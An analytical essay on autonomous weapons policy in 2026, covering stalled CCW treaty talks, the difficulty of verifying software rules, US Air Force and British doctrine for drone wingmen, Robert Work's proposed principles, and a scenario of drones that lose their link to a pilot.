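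Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They proposed finishing a draft in 2027. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms and more expert work on how existing law applies. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. France favoured negotiations but was prepared to accept less.

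The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate for further talks shrank.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
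| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text. The parties will decide only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They haven't committed to banning any weapon.

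Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold considers it a non-committal process that gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, though they already had that veto under the consensus rule. The majority failed to obtain a commitment to produce a treaty, but two more years of drafting could still give them better wording to use elsewhere.

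States that want a treaty have other ways to get one. At the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. By September, 70 of the 128 parties had expressed support for negotiations. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warns against moving the talks because Russia and the United States might not take part. A protocol agreed inside the CCW might not bind those two countries either, because each state decides whether to join.

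### Whether existing law is enough

Russia is right that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, so restricting them might lead to more deaths. Russia is a poor advocate for this argument because it keeps using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but the argument could still be true of a more accurate weapon.

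Austria wants a treaty partly for legal clarity, because otherwise each country will interpret the law in its own way. For example, two allied air forces judging proportionality could disagree about whether the attack is a drone's launch or its eventual strike. The United States concedes part of this when it asks for more work on how existing rules apply. But voluntary guidelines could also answer such questions, so the need for clarity alone does not show that a treaty is necessary.

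The stronger reason for a treaty is to forbid some things the law now allows. An autonomous drone that attacked soldiers in an isolated trench might be lawful today if it could spare the wounded and those surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons.

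A complete ban would be simple to teach and would stop commanders from relying on optimistic estimates of what software can recognise. It would also rule out a future drone that recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a drone in combat, and negotiators could set a date for reviewing the ban in case someone does.

States may abandon a ban when they feel threatened. ThePrint, an Indian news site, noted in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. Those withdrawals were public and gave other countries some warning, but a state could ignore a rule on autonomy secretly, without giving any warning.

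### Checking a rule about software

Inspectors can count bombers and missile silos, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval before it fires. A drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may have the same airframe, missile and radio, and differ only in one setting. Even if inspectors read the software, the drone's owner could load another version the next day, or keep one ready for the first day of a war.

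The description based on capability raises another problem. If "capable" refers to the software now on board, a state could take a drone outside the rules by deleting a file and restore the file within hours. If it also includes software that the owner could add, the rules would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a good computer.

States are also unlikely to show each other their code. Turkey, which has fired a missile from its own unmanned fighter, insisted that nothing in the September report required it to share source code or training data. Secrecy protects its manufacturers and makes its drones harder to fool, since an enemy who knew what a drone looked for could build better decoys.

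A drone's hardware gives outsiders some evidence of whether a person approves each attack. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antennas. The presence of a radio proves much less, because a drone wingman needs one whether or not its pilot approves each shot. States could require drones to keep a tamper-evident record of who approved each attack, and could give that record to investigators after a suspected violation. However, drones that explode on impact would destroy their records.

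Some rules of war work without inspectors. Nobody can check in advance that an enemy will spare prisoners, but the rule against killing them still affects how armies train, and courts can punish those who break it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work similarly for governments that intend to comply, because their lawyers would reject forbidden software before anyone bought it. It would do less to restrain a government that suspected its enemy of cheating. If that government expected heavy jamming of its control links, it would have a strong reason to keep a hidden autonomous mode.

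## What air force doctrine says and what it leaves out

In 2010 the US Air Force had no doctrine on aircraft that choose their own targets. *Autonomous UAS* (Palmer, 2010), written by an Air Force major at the service's staff college, reported that the Air Force expected its doctrine and policy to begin addressing "autonomous target engagement" between fiscal years 2010 and 2015, and "autonomous fight" between 2015 and 2025.

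The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy on time, in November 2012, early in fiscal year 2013. Air Force doctrine took longer. In April 2026, the US Air Force listed one current publication on artificial intelligence, a doctrine note from 2025, and none on Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), its drone wingmen. The directive covers which weapons officials may approve, but a squadron that receives an approved weapon still needs guidance on how to fight with it.

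Palmer expected autonomous aircraft to unsettle, in particular, the principle of centralised control and decentralised execution. Under this principle, a senior commander sets priorities for the whole air campaign, and people close to the fighting decide how to carry out their part. The principle appears in *Counterair Operations* (2019), the US Air Force's doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles until a new edition replaced it in 2023. In the 2019 edition, the Air Force accepts that modern communications let a general direct a mission from outside the cockpit, but considers this seldom, if ever, appropriate in air combat.

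A fighter pilot who directs nearby drones fits the principle well, but a general who approves each shot from a headquarters does not. Palmer warned that good communications could produce "Tactical Generals". If the link to a drone fails, the lowest level left is the drone's software, but the Air Force wrote the principle for people.

### Manuals for drones that surprise their operators

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) reports that Air Combat Command, which trains and equips US fighter units, has drafted more detailed guidance for CCAs in three volumes of operations manuals. Search, a test pilot who was the first in the Air Force to operate a CCA, has reviewed the drafts. Crews must follow such manuals. The three-volume sets for the service's other aircraft cover training, evaluation and operating procedures.

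Search still finds that operators have no guidance on how to judge whether a drone that does something unexpected has found a good solution or has a fault. An older drone that loses contact follows a fixed list of approved actions that its crew know. A CCA's software works out its own solutions, which is much of the reason for buying the aircraft. On the first live flight of the shared autonomy software in one of these drones, the aircraft only had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn and was ordered onto a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

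Search also gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would easily adjust the route, but the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. Under present rules, the Air Force could only change a service-wide publication, amend that aircraft's manual, or leave the problem alone.

Search proposes a single manual for supervising all such aircraft, like the service's existing manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation, which apply to many types of aircraft. The manual would use measured probabilities to rate how hard each task is for the software, and the rating would rise when the operator had little time to give commands. Search estimates that a person landing drones with a joystick can handle one, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds.

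This approach suits flying better than shooting. An unexpected turn may be a good idea, and an operator usually loses little by watching for a few seconds to see whether it was. But nobody can judge an unexpected missile launch on its merits until the missile hits. Search expects people to keep control of target selection and the use of weapons even when software flies the whole mission, so the manual would not establish who may delegate an attack.

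### British policy and the targeting contracts

Britain's Ministry of Defence says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. It also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI to identify, select and attack targets. This rule at least forbids having no human involvement, so Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, goes slightly too far in calling it vague to the point of meaninglessness. But a pilot who approved every shot and a commander who chose an area and launched a drone an hour ago could both claim to be involved. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same weakness.

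British policy may loosen. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* described pressure within the military establishment to reconsider it. The government had begun reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February. International law experts said no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. If they are right, ministers could allow it by changing their own policy, although the law of armed conflict would still apply to each attack.

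The ministry has given contracts to 26 companies for software to support targeting decisions in the British Army. Computer Weekly reports that these contracts will be the main route for delivering Asgard, the army's digital targeting system. A House of Lords committee had urged the government to "proceed with caution" on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the government replied that caution was already part of its approach.

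In November, Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) raised concerns about human control in Britain's targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure makes the problem of human control harder to solve, because without such records the ministry cannot tell whether new software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists.

British airmen also fly with allies, and the British government publishes NATO's air doctrine. NATO's listed changes for one recent edition include new command arrangements and a significantly updated chapter on space. Search expects allies starting their own programmes to follow American decisions about how to handle these drones by default. Allies that share software but not policy could have problems, for example if a British pilot took over American drones and the two countries had different rules on whether a drone may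 fire after losing its link.

### Seven principles proposed in 2021

Robert Work, who as deputy defense secretary had wanted an unmanned aircraft able to penetrate strong air defences, later drafted principles for using autonomous weapons in combat. CNAS published them in April 2021. In shortened form, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee every use, and must set the objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
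2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. This includes the decision to activate an autonomous weapon.
3. People cannot transfer their responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
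5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised limits that include area and time.
6. If the weapon's attack is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, people have exercised appropriate judgement. Keeping a person in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate any unintended attack on non-combatants.

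The principles are a think tank's proposal and are not binding. The fourth comes closest to usable doctrine, because a commander could turn it into a checklist. But it is hard to reconcile with a drone that searches for targets. Work wants the commander to know about "the intended target", but a commander who launches such a drone may not know that a particular target exists.

Work defends the sixth principle with the example of a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead picks its own vehicle within seconds, so a rule that a person must approve every strike would require 40 operators. The example is convincing when someone has already chosen the group of vehicles, but less convincing for a weapon that searches a large area by itself.

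Work's own history includes a weapon of that kind, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack any vehicle that matched its stored list. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target grew too high as the search became larger or longer. A commander who launched it to destroy enemy missile launchers would have satisfied the sixth principle by making a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack, so the officials applied a stricter test than that principle does.

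A small search area is safer but less useful. A circle of 62 square miles has a radius of about 4.4 miles, so a launcher photographed at its centre and driven away at 25 miles an hour would be outside it in less than eleven minutes. A data link would have let a person check each target, but Work notes that it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

### What air combat doctrine has to settle

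Spinelli's questions ranged from law to tactics. For an unmanned fighter, doctrine writers can break them down into nine practical questions, and published texts answer more of these for crews than for software.

Someone needs the authority to let a drone attack without further approval. Under the 2019 counterair doctrine, the commander of the whole operation or of its air forces normally sets the rules of engagement that let aircraft attack air defences they meet by chance. The same commanders could hold this authority over drones. The Air Force has so far promised that a person will decide on every weapon release, so it has not needed to say publicly who could permit a release without that decision.

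Commanders also have to choose the targets, the area and how long the mission lasts. Crews on a fighter sweep "seek out and destroy enemy aircraft or targets of opportunity in a designated area". A drone with the same order would be an autonomous weapon system. A crew can use judgement about anything the order leaves out, such as whether to leave an unusual contact alone. For a drone, the commander would have to list the types of target it may attack, perhaps starting with missiles and other unmanned aircraft, and set a time when its permission to attack ends. Neither Work's principles nor the directive sets a maximum area or time.

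The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01* (2023) defines combat identification as characterising an object accurately enough to support a decision to attack, but does not specify a required level of accuracy. It was published more than two years before the CCA prototypes flew. Commanders set the evidence required for each operation in rules of engagement, which they seldom publish.

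Palmer thought that a drone could accurately identify aircraft beyond visual range with the transponder queries and radar signatures that crewed fighters already used. It could also check an aircraft's position against those of friendly aircraft reported over a data link. But he warned that jammers and decoys were making such methods less dependable. Doctrine writers would have to decide how many of these checks an aircraft must fail before a drone may fire on it, and what to do if jamming prevents one of them.

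The Air Force's public statements about CCAs do not cover what a drone does when it loses its link, though the draft manuals may. Palmer pointed out that commanders could protect a drone from hackers by cutting its links, but they could not then call off a strike. Work treats the ability to intervene as optional. A time limit set before take-off works without a radio, but it cannot adjust to events during the flight.

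The Air Force has a separate publication on sharing airspace. Military controllers generally use two methods. Under positive control, they watch aircraft on radar and instruct them by radio. Under procedural control, they assign areas, heights and times in advance. A drone that has lost its link can follow only procedural control. It is safe for other aircraft if it stays inside its assigned area and nobody has changed that area since the link failed. If controllers have since removed a corner of the area and sent an airliner through it, the drone could endanger the airliner.

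Work would require an investigation after an unintended attack on non-combatants, but he does not specify what data the weapon must store. The 2019 counterair doctrine requires planners to arrange in advance how they will measure success, which is not the same as counting mistakes. To tell a software fault from a badly chosen threshold, investigators would need the sensor data, the drone's estimate of the target's identity, the software version, the limits in force and the time the link failed. Unlike a one-way attack drone, an unmanned fighter can usually return with this data.

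Search's main complaint is about crew training. He wants simulators to show how reliable the software is at each task, and operators to ask whether the conditions in training match those in combat. Software with excellent training data can still fail if its sensors perform worse in war or if the latest update contains a bug. Crews also need practice at setting limits before take-off, because they may be unable to make any further decisions if the link is lost.

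### Four drones without a link

Suppose a fighter pilot is directing four drones to protect a tanker 60 miles behind them. An enemy jams the pilot's link to the drones. Four minutes later, the drones detect three aircraft 80 miles ahead, flying towards the tanker at 600 miles an hour. None answers an identification query. If the aircraft are hostile and their missiles have a range of 60 miles, they can fire at the tanker in eight minutes.

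Under the Air Force's promise, the drones must not fire. Holding fire would save a friendly flight with the wrong codes but leave the tanker unprotected against a hostile one. A drone that had passed the senior reviews under the Pentagon's directive could be allowed to fire, but someone would still have to write its orders.

An order to "defend the tanker" would leave too much to the software. For example, Palmer's check against friendly positions becomes less reliable as the drones' last report ages. The report is four minutes old, so a friendly aircraft flying at 600 miles an hour could now be anywhere within 40 miles of its reported position, an area of about 5,000 square miles. If the report showed three friendly fighters 30 miles from where the unknown aircraft are now, the drones cannot rule out that the unknown aircraft are those fighters. After another eight minutes without a new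 report, the radius is 120 miles and the check is almost useless.

A commander could write a more careful order before take-off for what the drones do if they lose the link. They stay between the tanker and any approaching aircraft, and one flies ahead to look while the other three hang back. Until 12.20, they may fire inside the patrol area, but only at an aircraft that has already attacked or is of a type that no friendly force flies. After 12.20, they fly home along an agreed corridor.

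The drone sent ahead at the same speed would meet the unknown aircraft in four minutes, when they are still four minutes from firing range. A commander would hesitate to send a pilot so close. Cloud might hide the aircraft from the drone's camera, and the drones would then have to hold their fire. If the unknown aircraft shot the drone down, that would be strong evidence that they were hostile, but not proof, because a friendly crew might also fire at an unidentified drone coming straight at them.

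The other three drones may still be able to exchange data with one another at short range. Agreement among them would add little assurance if they all ran the same software. They would also have to divide up the targets. Palmer described swarms that request a person's consent to attack and then select among themselves which drone will do it. Jamming the pilot's link would stop the drones from getting consent, but they could still select which of them would attack.

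Under this order the drones would sometimes hold their fire against real attackers. The tanker's crew could reduce the danger by turning away when the unknown aircraft appeared. If the tanker flew at 480 miles an hour, the aircraft would gain on it by only two miles a minute and need 40 minutes to come within range. The crew might not be able to see the threat, so they would need instructions to turn away if the drones lost their link. Fighters waiting for fuel might then have to go home, but that is much better than losing the tanker or shooting down three friendly aircraft.

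Even if the link came back after a few minutes, the pilot might still have little control. *Search* describes a pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and can send the drones only one command every five minutes. The unknown aircraft would fly 50 miles in that time. Whoever gives the order therefore also has to specify whether permission to fire ends when the link returns or only when the pilot cancels it.

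### Whether doctrine should follow experience

Orders this detailed may be premature, because doctrine usually records what forces have learned and very few pilots have flown with CCAs. An officer in the Air Force's experimental unit told Air & Space Forces Magazine that before the unit received the aircraft, it had only "a bunch of whiteboard ideas" about tactics. AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* describes the service developing tactics alongside the aircraft because the programme is moving so fast. Search's test flight also supports waiting, since few doctrine writers would have expected trouble with a task as simple as staying inside an area.

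Experience can also mislead. The US Army's use of the Patriot against Iraqi missiles in 1991 is an example. Exercises over American ranges will teach pilots a lot about their drones, but they cannot reproduce everything a capable enemy would do to the data links.

Air forces need trials to settle some of the nine matters, such as the identification threshold and the number of drones per pilot, because these depend on how the software and the pilots perform. Trials cannot determine which commander should have the authority to delegate an attack. The rules on records have to come before the trials, because doctrine writers can learn little from a drone's mistakes if it does not store the reasons for them.

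If the Air Force writes doctrine early, a poor rule may stay in force for years. Nearly four years separated the last two editions of the counterair doctrine, and a supplier can change a drone's software many times in that period. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* argues that the service must build doctrine, training and policy as quickly as the aircraft. An interim publication with a date for revision would be an easy way to start. It could keep the present rule that drones may not fire without a pilot's approval, name the commander who may change that rule, and require the records needed to judge whether the change was safe.
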